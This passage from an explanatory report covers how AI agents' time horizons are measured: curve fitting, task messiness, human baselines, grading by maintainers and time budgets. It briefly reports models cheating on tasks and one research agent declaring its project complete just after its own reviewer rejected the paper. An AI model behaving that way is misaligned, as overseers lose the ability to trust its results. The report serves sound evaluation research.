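In its January note, METR explained that its logistic curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and the bottom of the success curve separately. If an agent starts passing more of the tasks that it usually fails, its fitted curve may become shallower and its 80% horizon may fall, even if it does no worse on the easier tasks. METR doesn't regard the logistic curve as a theory of why agents fail and would prefer a more flexible one, but it has too few tasks to estimate many more parameters and wanted a method that people could easily understand. It also estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than its whole suite contains.

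In its March analysis, METR fitted 11 other curves to Claude Opus 4.6's results, including the Weibull, curves that never quite reach 100%, and simple rolling averages. Reasonable choices changed the agent's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. METR then compared how well the curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The logistic curve with one steepness for all systems did best, and the Weibull and most other versions of the logistic did nearly as well.

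The analysis also showed that a few failures on easy tasks strongly flatten a logistic curve, because the fit penalizes each one heavily. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

Errors in the recorded task lengths also flatten the curve. To estimate their effect, METR added more random errors to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to error-free lengths. For Opus 4.6, this correction reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, to about seven and a half hours, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. The ratio between the two fell from about ten to six. METR stressed that the method is very uncertain and couldn't rule out any reduction in the 50% horizon from zero to 60%.

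Failures on easy tasks and errors in the recorded task lengths would also lower Hamilton's κ. A shallow curve can therefore come from a mix of tasks, failures on easy ones or inaccurate lengths, even if an agent's reliability doesn't change as it works. METR considers the choice of curve less important than the choice of tasks, which alone can make a horizon too high or too low by about a factor of two.

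### The flat stretch and how to read it

Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes by fitting the kind of flexible curve METR had said it would prefer. They used a spline, a smooth curve built from short polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots, with four knots between its ends. The simpler of their two models is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

where α is the ability of the AI system and f is the spline, which converts human time into difficulty. If f were a straight line, this would be METR's logistic curve with a shared steepness. METR had tried splines too, but it fitted a separate one to each system and they predicted no better than the logistic. Nguyen and Fithian used one spline for all 26 systems, so every system's results helped to determine its shape.

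Both of their models scored better on average than the shared-steepness logistic on all 12 measures when tested on task families left out of the fit. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. The spline and the logistic gave nearly the same curve for the strongest systems.

None of the simple accounts predicts the flat stretch. For a system with an 8-minute horizon, a constant hazard rate implies that success falls from 84% on 2-minute tasks to 7% on 30-minute tasks, and the logistic curve from the worked example implies a fall from 77% to 24%. If failure depends on the number of steps, a 30-minute task in this suite must have had only a few more risky steps than a 2-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian don't offer a cause. Apart from the time people spent reading instructions, the tasks in this range may happen to differ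 in other ways that offset the extra length.

Within the flat stretch, a small gain in ability moves a horizon a long way, so equal distances on METR's graph don't always represent equal improvements. Horizons in this stretch are also unreliable for ranking systems. Two systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes had similar success rates on tasks of every length, so the gap between their horizons is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

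Nguyen and Fithian suggest comparing the estimated abilities, α, in such cases. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own spline did. METR's figures for the older systems may therefore work better as general ability scores than as literal task lengths.

Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to METR's original tasks. Their fit is compatible with the flat stretch because that stretch covers just under four of the suite's 17 doublings.

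Nguyen and Fithian also warn against assuming that the nearly straight line above 30 minutes will continue past 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks. If difficulty levels off beyond that point, a small improvement could increase a system's horizon from days to weeks. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon could barely change while the system continues to improve.

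## Why tasks of equal length differ in difficulty

METR's curves describe the average task of a given length, but many tasks are much easier or harder than that average. GPT-5 passed every run on some two-hour tasks and failed every run on others, so difficulty must depend on more than length. Agents do worse than length predicts on untidy tasks and on work that requires knowledge of a particular project. They also do worse when a person, rather than an automatic test, judges the whole result. Researchers have had much less success identifying which property makes a given task unusually hard.

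### Residuals

A residual is the success rate observed on a task minus the rate predicted from its length. The o3 curve from the worked example predicts a 64% success rate on a 55-minute task. If o3 passes two of eight runs on such a task, its success rate is 25% and the residual is −39 percentage points. If it passes all eight, the residual is +36 points.

Residuals also contain luck and measurement error. If o3's true chance of passing a task were 64%, its pass rate over eight runs would typically differ from 64% by about 17 points through luck alone. An error in the recorded task length can distort the residual as much. If a task recorded as 55 minutes really took people four hours, the correct prediction would be 34% instead of 64%, and the task would look 30 points too hard for its recorded length even if it were no harder than a typical four-hour task.

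Kwa and colleagues divided each model's residuals by its predicted success rates and compared the results across models. The correlation between two models' scaled residuals was about 0.38, compared with 0.71 for their raw success rates. Luck in separate runs can't produce this correlation, so models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. Errors in the recorded lengths could account for some of the correlation, because a wrong length distorts the prediction for every model in the same direction.

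Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function while testing it sparingly, so it couldn't easily check whether its answer was right. Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle for the same reason in other failed runs, and suspected that this was one of several problems agents have with messy tasks.

### Messy tasks

To test this suspicion, two contractors and a researcher at METR checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features of untidy real work. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has. These are five of them:

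| Feature | A task has it if |
|---|---|
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something the agent can't replace, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their best possible score in the first half of their work |
| Changing environment | The surroundings change in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing |
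| Unclear causes | The agent can't easily tell whether an effect came from its own actions |
| No way to check | The agent has to do substantial work to find out whether its answer is right |

An agent trying to speed up a computer network might not be able to tell what caused a slowdown. If the network sometimes slows down on its own, the agent may blame its latest change and undo an improvement.

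The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. On HCAST tasks, each extra point lowered success by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate predicted from task length. Near an agent's horizon, doubling task length lowers its success rate by about 14 points, so one extra messy feature has more than half the effect of a doubling. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not (R² ≈ 0.25).

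The estimate applies only to fairly tidy tasks. Kwa and colleagues would give writing a good research paper a messiness score between 9 and 15. If the same straight line continued to a score of 12, the success rate on such a task would be 71 percentage points lower than on a task of average messiness and equal length. An agent that passes half of the average tasks can't fall by 71 points, so the line must flatten somewhere, and METR has no tasks that could show where.

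Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose the messiness features partly because current models seemed to struggle with them. This makes messiness look more important than a neutral choice of features would, and a correction for messiness may work poorly on models from much earlier or later. Within the period they studied, though, better models didn't close the gap between messier and tidier tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points for both kinds between January 2023 and May 2025.

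Longer tasks were also messier, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores. The researchers removed the effect of length first and then related messiness to what was left, which attributes any effect the two share to length. If messiness and the logarithm of length had a correlation of 0.5, estimating both effects together in a simple linear model would raise the estimated drop in performance for each messy feature from 8 points to about 11, and would make the effect of length smaller. Some of the decline in performance with length may therefore be due to messiness.

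### Factors graded by GPT-5.4

A researcher with access to METR's task data later looked for more specific causes by putting GPT-5.4 inside each HCAST and RE-Bench task environment, with the tools an agent would have, and asking it to grade the task on about 25 factors. Nearly all were yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent can easily check its score, whether it can undo its mistakes, whether the task resembles the material that AI companies train on, and whether a team could divide up the work. The researcher then compared the grades with the average residuals of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

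Before running the full analysis, the researcher named three factors as the most promising. One was whether a task has an easy way to estimate the score and requires no new ideas. Another was whether an agent can solve the task by improving its score in small steps with known methods, or the task is so routine that the agent doesn't need to improve step by step. All three factors had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was in the opposite direction from what was expected.

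Only one factor in the wider set gave a significant result in the expected direction. Tasks that an agent could solve by combining methods it already knew were somewhat easier than their length predicted, but this result was barely significant, and on only one of the three statistical measures. No factor reliably identified the unusually hard tasks.

The grades are a weak point. The researcher spot-checked some and found them reasonable, but admitted that several definitions were vague and that judging a grade sometimes required a better understanding of the task. GPT-5.4 had no reference solutions, which would have helped it judge how much new thinking a task needs, and it had to guess what other companies' models had trained on. Frequent mistakes in these judgments would make a real effect look weak, and better statistics couldn't recover the missing information. The residuals are also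 flawed. For example, a run in which a model cheats scores zero even if the model could have solved the task honestly.

This result does not necessarily contradict METR's messiness study, because the two studies tested different things. METR added up 16 features, and a total can predict failure even if no single feature does. METR also chose its features with the failures of older models in mind, and warned that they might fit later models less well. Messiness was clearly associated with failure in early 2025, but nobody has yet shown which parts of it still matter.

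Training remains a plausible cause despite the weak result. On AXRP, Rein accepted the objection that METR's tasks may overstate what AI systems can do outside software, because developers concentrate on software. Training may also help with some software tasks more than others. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed some coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a program with 16,000 lines of code. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and the steepness of the worked example would pass about 16% of 80-hour tasks, so a few successes at this length needn't be surprising. But METR has speculated that agents do better on MirrorCode than on its own suite because the tasks have precise specifications that an agent can check its work against, or because companies already train on similar work.

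### Maintainers and contractors

Two tasks can also have the same recorded length because different kinds of people did them. Kwa and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on five recent issues from one of METR's code repositories, and split one into two because it described unrelated jobs. They recorded how long the maintainers took to fix each issue and paid outside contractors to try most of them. Maintainers scored every solution as a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before merging it into the project. A solution earned 1 if they could merge it as is, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong.

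| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Average score of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.56 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 minutes | Not timed | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0.62 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | Not timed | 0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.01 |

Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The difference was largest on Issue 11, the request for comments in ten Python files, which no model completed in 30 runs. This issue took a maintainer five minutes, the same as two others on which the models did fairly well.

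Contractor time matched the models' results better than maintainer time did. The models' horizons on METR's suite were about 9, 29 and 39 minutes. With those horizons and the steepness from the worked example, the predicted average success rate on the four issues with both times is about 70% using the maintainers' times as task lengths and about 25% using the contractors'. The models' actual average score was 30%, though this includes some partial credit and so isn't exactly a success rate.

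However, contractor time did not predict which of the four issues the models would find harder. It predicts success rates between 21% and 28% on all of them, whereas the models scored around 60% on two and almost zero on the others. Four issues from a single repository are also too few to establish a general rule. The contractor's solution to Issue 8 scored only 0.25, so the 113 minutes does not measure a successful attempt.

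Maintainers are faster mainly because they have prior context, which is relevant knowledge that the task description doesn't contain. Someone who has fixed earlier bugs in a program can guess which file to check for a new one. They also know whether the organisation would prefer a quick repair or a thorough one. METR therefore advises people to think of its two-hour tasks as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer.

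Models and contractors both lacked this context, but they struggled with different things. Contractors often had to learn a tool or review a statistical method. The models knew the tools and methods but had trouble with the wider demands of a real codebase. Contractor time may still be a good predictor of difficulty for models on average, even though contractors spend that time on different parts of a task from those that models find hard.

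### Judging the whole work

The models' low scores on METR's issues may be due to the grading as well as to missing context. Maintainers judged those solutions as complete pieces of work, while HCAST uses a program to score the result. A solution can pass the tests and still be poorly documented or so badly written that nobody would want to maintain it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two kinds of scoring on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% (±19 points) of its runs. For a model with its one-hour horizon, the logistic curve predicts a success rate of about 44% on 1.3-hour tasks.

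For these two projects, the maintainers' times predicted the test results quite well. If contractors had needed even five times as long, the predicted success rate would have been only 16%. This suggests that strict scoring explains part of the poor results on METR's internal issues. But the two projects were unusually well documented, which may have reduced the advantage of knowing them.

METR staff then manually reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had problems with documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one still had an error in its main function. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the average time for the original work. The agent had done much of the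 job, but all-or-nothing scoring doesn't measure partial progress.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions and 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, without being told which came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions. Even after allowing for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests.

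The scoring rule made a large difference to the models' time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR is confident that the horizons differ greatly, but not of their exact values. SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths and gives human times only as estimates in broad ranges, so some of the horizons depend on extending the curve beyond the data. The reviewers also rejected a third of the solutions that people had already merged, and reviewing that strict would give any author a short horizon.

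The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults, so the results show how the agents performed in this setup rather than the limit of what they can do. The solutions in this study were also much simpler than those in the earlier one, with the human versions changing an average of 17 lines of code, compared with over 500. This may be why maintainers accepted some of the AI solutions here, while METR's staff accepted none in the earlier study.

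In both studies, the human time covers the whole job, but automatic tests check only part of it. A maintainer's 80 minutes might include half an hour spent writing documentation and tests, which don't affect the agent's score. HCAST avoids this mismatch because its baseliners work towards the same automatic score as the agents, but it leaves out much of what makes real work hard. Neither study establishes whether scoring the whole job makes success rates fall faster as tasks get longer. It plausibly could, since a reviewer can find more faults in a larger piece of work.

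### Does length itself cause failure?

In its summary of the 2025 paper, METR suggests that agents struggle more with putting together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. If so, length itself causes failure. But METR's long tasks aren't extended versions of its short ones. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script that infers the rules for converting a data file takes 56 minutes. The second task also requires programming and inference. If longer tasks tend to involve harder kinds of work, success will fall with length even when length itself has no effect.

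A reader raised this objection in an online discussion of the paper, and argued that a fairer comparison for the Wikipedia task would be an hour-long search for a fact buried in a very long article, which early language models might have done well. The same reader worried that HCAST tasks might be harder than SWAA tasks for reasons unrelated to length, but thought that the relation between length and difficulty looked about as strong within each suite as across them.

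Another participant calculated that task length explained 48% of the variation in success within HCAST, 27% within SWAA and 1% within RE-Bench, compared with about 80% across all three. When this participant left out the HCAST tasks whose lengths were researchers' estimates, the 48% fell to 41%. It may have fallen because researchers had estimated longer times for tasks that looked hard, or because removing these tasks narrowed the range of lengths.

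A narrow range of task lengths weakens the relation between length and difficulty. RE-Bench tasks all take about eight hours, so length can't explain much of the variation in their difficulty, and SWAA tasks take only 1 to 30 seconds. A narrow range is a less convincing explanation for HCAST, where the longest task takes 1,800 times as long as the shortest. Length explains nearly half of the variation in difficulty there, but more than half remains unexplained.

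A METR researcher replied that the wider objection, that long tasks may be harder in other ways, was a real concern. The team was collecting work from open-source projects for a more representative sample of long tasks. That sample would show whether the relation holds in ordinary software work, but it wouldn't separate length from other causes of difficulty, because long jobs in real projects may also be more complicated. *InteractiveWorld* compares tasks within families, which removes some of the differences between kinds of work but not the differences within a family.

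If long software tasks are usually hard, METR can still use length to predict failure on similar tasks, even if length itself isn't the cause. The cause matters when someone changes the task. Breaking a long job into short pieces should help if agents lose track of what they're doing over many steps, but not if one of the pieces requires an idea the agent can't find.

An experiment could separate the effects of length and content by changing each independently. Researchers could make versions of the data-conversion task with 10, 20 and 40 fields, all with the same kind of rules, then time people and run agents on each version. They could also keep the human time constant while changing one other property, such as whether the agent has a program that checks its answer. If the agents' success rate fell only in the first set of tests, the cause would be length, and if it fell only in the second,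 the cause would be the other property.

In the same online discussion, the participant who calculated the figures claimed that adding fields to such a task hardly affects success, but gave no systematic results. A proper test would need fields that depend on one another, so that an agent must remember its earlier work. If each field can be converted separately, METR would regard the larger version as the same short task done many times. Sinha and colleagues' running totals have this dependence, but adding numbers is very different from software engineering.

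METR has come closest to such an experiment with a single HCAST task, in which the agent searches a set of folders for a fact in a research report. Kwa and colleagues replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names, and changed the question so that it no longer named the report. After these changes, the time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, and o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

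The original question mentioned the "AR report", but the document was called the "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact words, found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely and found the document more often. If the roughly 100 runs were divided evenly between the two versions, the true change in o1's success rate could be anywhere from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 35. The logistic curve, with o1's horizon of 39 minutes, predicts a fall of about 17 points. The researchers changed both the question and the file names, so we can't tell from this test how the extra searching alone would have affected o1's success.

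## The same task with more time allowed

Long tasks may demand different skills from short ones, but researchers can remove most of that difference by giving people and agents different amounts of time on the same task. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, while the time budget is the time allowed for an attempt, so a ten-minute repair with an eight-hour budget is still a ten-minute task.

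The experiment works best on open-ended tasks where the score can keep rising, such as making a program run as fast as possible. Each score can then be treated as a separate task, whose length is the time people usually need to reach it. If engineers usually cut the running time by 10% in two hours and by 30% in twenty, then a 10% cut is a two-hour task and a 30% cut is a twenty-hour task. Plotting score against time shows whether people or agents gain more from extra hours. The hours aren't necessarily alike, though, because later improvements may require better ideas than the first ones.

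### RE-Bench and PaperBench

Wijk and colleagues made this comparison on RE-Bench in November 2024 and found that agents did better than human experts on small time budgets and worse on large ones. In July, METR (2026) still described this pattern as typical of agents. On RE-Bench, the starting solution scores 0 and a fixed, better result scores 1, so doubling a score means twice as much progress along that scale, but not necessarily twice as much work.

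Agents could split a large time budget on RE-Bench into several shorter attempts. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) note in *OWE-Bench* that some agents did best with half-hour attempts, while others scored higher with fewer, two-hour attempts. An agent that restarts every 30 minutes never has to keep track of more than half an hour's work, so its score on a large budget reflects the value of repeated tries as well as sustained effort.

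*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed one agent and a group of people over much longer attempts. The task was to reproduce a machine-learning paper's results without seeing the original code. Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four papers, with three attempts at each. OpenAI's o1 worked for 36 hours, and the researchers graded its work at 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours.

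The agent led at first but improved little after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook the agent after 24 hours. On the three papers with full human attempts, people scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

Some of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the scores. The human figure is the best of three attempts, and only the person who was ahead after a week continued, whereas o1's is an average over repeated runs. People could also use AI assistants. These advantages could move the crossing point by many hours, but they don't explain why o1 gained so little after its first hour.

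PaperBench also showed that agents often don't use all the time they are given. In the main test, which had a 12-hour limit, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early. When the researchers removed the option to stop and changed the instructions, o1's average score on all 20 papers rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

### The expenditure horizon

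METR's July note compares people and agents by cost instead of time. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which human and AI spending buy the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and a person above it.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 successive records. Two contributors estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total and cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours of work per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind each record, then scaled the estimates up to match what the contributors reported. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded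 to $2,500.

Six AI models then worked on the code from March 2026, each with a budget of about $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster.

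The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Between the last two rows, the human cost rises fourfold and the horizons rise by roughly as much. The agents' curves were almost flat by then. Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% at $3,300 and 1.4% at $14,400, so a large error in the human estimate changes the horizon a lot but barely changes the agent's gain. The finding that agents slow down is therefore more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

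The costs aren't fully comparable either. METR counted computing costs for agents, where they made up 70% to 90% of most bills, but not for people, who spent little on computing. It also probably underestimated human effort, since it couldn't count all the thinking and earlier research behind each record. Both omissions make agents look worse. On the other hand, the contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be worth merging.

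### Why agents' gains slow down

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach them all. If each works alone, the shares they have picked after spending x are

agent: λ(1 − e^(−r_A·x))

person: 1 − e^(−r_H·x)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and r_A and r_H are the rates at which the agent and the person find them. Suppose that 40% are within reach, and that in an hour the agent finds apples at a rate of 0.2 and the person at 0.02:

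| Hours | Picked by the agent | Picked by the person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 4% |
| 8 | 32% | 15% |
| 25 | 40% | 39% |
| 48 | 40% | 62% |

This invented agent never gets tired, confused or careless, but it loses its lead after about a day because it has no improvements left that it can make. Running it again from where it stopped would add almost nothing, which is why an agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget can't double its gain by spending another $1,000. It would also do worse on code that other agents had already improved. When METR ran its test, at least four of the speedrun's records were already credited partly to AI agents, according to a review that METR (2026) published in April.

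Agents may also slow down because of the length of the work itself. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents working on AI research tasks typically stopped improving after about nine hours, and linked this to losing track of the work as material accumulated. A third possibility is that an agent commits early to one approach and then can't abandon it. Starting over should help an agent that has lost track or is stuck on one approach, but not one that has run out of improvements it is able to make.

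*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) calculates how much fresh starts should help. If one side makes n independent attempts at a task and the other makes m, every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with odds of n to m. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a gap of 400 points, so making ten times as many attempts gains 400 points, whatever the task.

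They compared this with the progress of four agents on 14 open-ended problems, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. At first, several agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing was better than starting again. By the end, all four were gaining less than that. On one puzzle about packing shapes, Kimi K2.7 passed this turning point at 38 million tokens. Three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The long session can't have exhausted what the model could find, since fresh sessions found better solutions. On this puzzle, at least, being stuck explains the slowdown better than the apple-picking model does.

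### Whether people still lead on long budgets

Liu and colleagues also compared agents with people in the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, programming competitions whose problems have no known best solution. The longer contests last one to two weeks, and *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) describes contestants steadily improving their programs through repeated testing. On one past contest, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 improved quickly and then levelled off within runs rated up to 72 hours. The ten best human contestants overtook both after several days. Across seven long contests, the leading contestants gained more from each doubling of time than from the one before.

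This is good evidence that the human advantage on long time budgets lasted into 2026, but only for exceptional people. A typical contest attracts about 1,000 participants, and choosing those with the best final results favours people who happened to improve late. The clock also started at each person's first submission, so earlier work wasn't counted. Only one contest compared people and agents on the same time scale.

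Newer models can make good use of more time, although comparisons with people are lacking. Cole and colleagues tested six models on 26 engineering tasks, with limits from 1/128 of the full time to the full 4 to 18 hours. All six scored higher with more time. Each doubling of the limit raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 5 points out of 100. For Claude Fable 5.2, the gain per doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. Astra led by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, the two were level at a quarter, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full time.

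AI agents therefore don't always plateau early. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests agents on creating training data for other models, found an even larger effect of time. Kimi K3's score on the same 24 tasks rose from 0.184 with 45 minutes to 0.541 with three hours. Neither benchmark shows whether people would have gained more from the extra time, so humans may still have an advantage. But the results suggest that the crossing points measured with older models may no longer hold.

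Gains eventually slowed even within *OWE-Bench*. On two tasks, scores rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full run but only 2 in the last. Yet for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, one full-length run beat the better of two half-length runs by 5.7 points across five tasks. On the packing puzzle, by contrast, three sessions were better than one. The results probably differ because the models and tasks reached their turning points at different budgets.

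### Time allowed and time used

A longer time limit can raise an agent's score even if the agent usually doesn't use the extra time. Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an electric aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with the eight-hour limit, although 38 of the 48 runs with that limit finished within four hours. When told it had four hours, the model often stopped after about one. It apparently planned its work around the limit, so a low score under a short limit doesn't prove that the agent ran out of time.

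Comparing runs that happened to last different lengths of time doesn't show whether a longer time limit would help. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 135 submissions by nine agents on research problems and found no sign that longer runs produced better work. But the study didn't vary the time limit, and the slowest agents were also among the weakest. Their results can make long runs look useless even if every agent would do better with more time.

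Some agents leave most of a large budget unspent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents worked for days on research projects, and both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the paper. The other tried and dismissed six approaches within 14 hours and did not change its final approach in the remaining 110 hours.

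### A plateau is not a failure on a long task

The time people need to overtake an agent differs from the agent's 50% time horizon. People overtook o1 on PaperBench only after 24 hours, but o1's horizon on METR's suite was 39 minutes. PaperBench gives credit for each part of the work, so o1 could stay ahead for a day with most of the paper still unreproduced, but it would have failed if passing had required every part.

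Mistakes also do less harm on open-ended tasks than on many other long tasks. An agent keeps its best solution, so a bad idea at hour ten wastes time but doesn't undo the gains from hour two. By contrast, on a task with 50 necessary parts, an agent that completes 49 still fails. An agent that levels off on the NanoGPT speedrun might therefore still complete a 40-hour software project if every part is within its ability, and agents have completed some much longer projects on MirrorCode. Steady improvement on an open-ended task doesn't show that an agent could finish all 50 parts of a project.

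The time allowed still matters for tasks with a pass mark. METR acknowledges that the time-horizon method doesn't fully specify an agent's budget. If every task has the same token limit, an agent may fail the longest ones because it runs out of tokens, and its success rate will then fall more steeply with task length than its ability alone would explain. Evaluators could check for this by repeating the long tasks with double the limit. If the agent passes many more of them, the original limit caused some of the failures.

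## Using human completion data to check difficulty ratings

A token limit that is too low can make long tasks look harder than they are, and wrong task lengths can distort the results just as badly. Timed human attempts help evaluators find both wrong lengths and faulty tasks. Five checks cover the main problems:

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| At least one person can complete each task | Nobody has passed, and a reference solution fails too |
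| Rated times match measured times | People take several times the rated time, especially at one end of the scale |
| People fail longer tasks more often | Human success stays level or rises with task length |
| Every length band has enough timed tasks | A band has few tasks, or relies mostly on estimates |
| Tasks with large residuals work properly | The scorer rejects correct work or accepts wrong answers |

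Human completion times can be used to check difficulty ratings only after broken tasks have been ruled out, because the time people spend on a broken task doesn't measure its difficulty. The ratings also need to be checked before comparing failure rates at different task lengths, since those rates are hard to compare if tasks are in the wrong bands.

### At least one person can complete the task

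Baseliners' results often don't settle whether a task's difficulty rating is accurate. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 (about 66 of 228) had no valid measured time, in some cases because too few people had succeeded. For these tasks, METR used an expert's estimate.

A few failures don't show that a task is impossible. METR typically had about four attempts per task. If half of all competent people can complete a task, all four attempts will fail about 6% of the time, so in a suite of 228 such tasks, about 14 would have no successes despite being possible. If only one person in five can complete it, all four will fail 41% of the time, and an evaluator would need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

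Running a reference solution through the scorer takes less work than having a person complete the task. If a correct solution fails, the scorer is broken. But a reference solution doesn't test the instructions, because its author already knows what the scorer expects. Someone who hasn't seen the solution should also complete the task from the instructions alone, even if they take too long for their completion time to be useful.

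METR dropped SWAA tasks that more than one tester failed. This strict rule makes sense for questions meant to take seconds, but on longer tasks it would remove hard tasks along with broken ones and could hide a real decline in human success.

### Rated times match measured times

SWE-bench Verified shows what can go wrong when a benchmark relies on labels. Annotators judged how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, and chose one of four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, or over 4 hours. Kwa and colleagues needed a single length for each band. For the shortest they assumed 3.9 minutes, which is the geometric mean of 1 and 15. They also had contractors complete a few of the issues:

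| Label | Geometric midpoint | Contractors' times |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 hours | Two tasks, 2 to 3 hours |

Three of the four short tasks took longer than their labels allow, while both longer tasks stayed within theirs. The geometric mean time for the short tasks was 33 minutes, more than eight times the assumed 3.9 minutes. Four tasks are too few to determine the size of the error, since a 95% confidence interval for the typical time runs from about 6 minutes to 3 hours. But even the lower end is above 3.9 minutes, so the assumed length was very probably too short for contractors.

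The labels may still be right for engineers who know the code, since maintainers are much faster than contractors. Suppose finding the relevant part of an unfamiliar program takes 25 minutes. A 4-minute repair then takes a newcomer 29 minutes, about seven times as long, while a two-hour repair takes 2 hours 25 minutes, about a fifth longer. A fixed delay like this would produce the pattern in the table.

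An evaluator can check a benchmark's ratings by timing similar people on a random sample of tasks from every band, then dividing the measured times by the rated times. If people take twice the rated time in every band, doubling all the ratings corrects them. An error that varies with task length is more serious because it distorts the relative lengths of short and long tasks.

### How an error at one end tilts the results

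A weak AI system passes mainly the easiest tasks, so its horizon depends heavily on the lengths recorded for those tasks. A stronger system's horizon depends more on the lengths of longer tasks. If only the short tasks have the wrong length, the weak system's horizon will be wrong, but the strong system's will change little.

Kwa and colleagues found a difference of this kind. Claude 3 Opus's horizon was 7.8 times as long on METR's own tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, which is close to the size of the error in the shortest label. For o1, a stronger model, the ratio was 0.8.

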